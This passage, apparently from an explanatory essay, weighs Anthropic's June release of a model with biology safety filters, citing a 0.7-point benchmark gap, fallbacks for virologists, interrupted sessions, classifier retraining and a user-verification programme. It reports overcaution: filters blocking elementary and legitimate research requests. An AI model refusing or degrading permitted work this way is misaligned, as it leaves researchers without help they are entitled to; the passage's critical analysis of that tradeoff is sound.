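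An average score can hide such a loss. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its filters on, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks in which the filters intervened. The gap is only 0.7 percentage points, but the average includes tasks that didn't trigger the filters, which don't help a virologist whose every request falls back. The Next Web also reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task, so the fallback gave them none of the expected benefit.

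The strongest argument for the June decision is that the alternative Anthropic rejected, waiting for a more precise filter, would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and others who never ask about biology. Biology researchers would have had to wait either way. This argument justifies a temporary block, but it gets weaker the longer professionals lack access.

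It also does not justify how broadly the June filter applied to elementary questions. Anthropic retrained the classifier in "several weeks" and removed most of those fallbacks. The company chose the release date, so it could have done more of this work before launch by accepting a short delay. Amodei's November decision to hold back new models until the filters improve gives more priority to fixing filters before release.

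For professional research, the best remedy so far is verifying users, because it adds information that the text does not contain. In the worked example, a check that passed 95% of legitimate users allowed a strict filter for everyone else with little harm to legitimate research. The programme will come close to that only if it also accepts small laboratories, new companies and scientists outside the United States. Anthropic could show how close it is by publishing the share of legitimate applicants it accepts and how long they wait.
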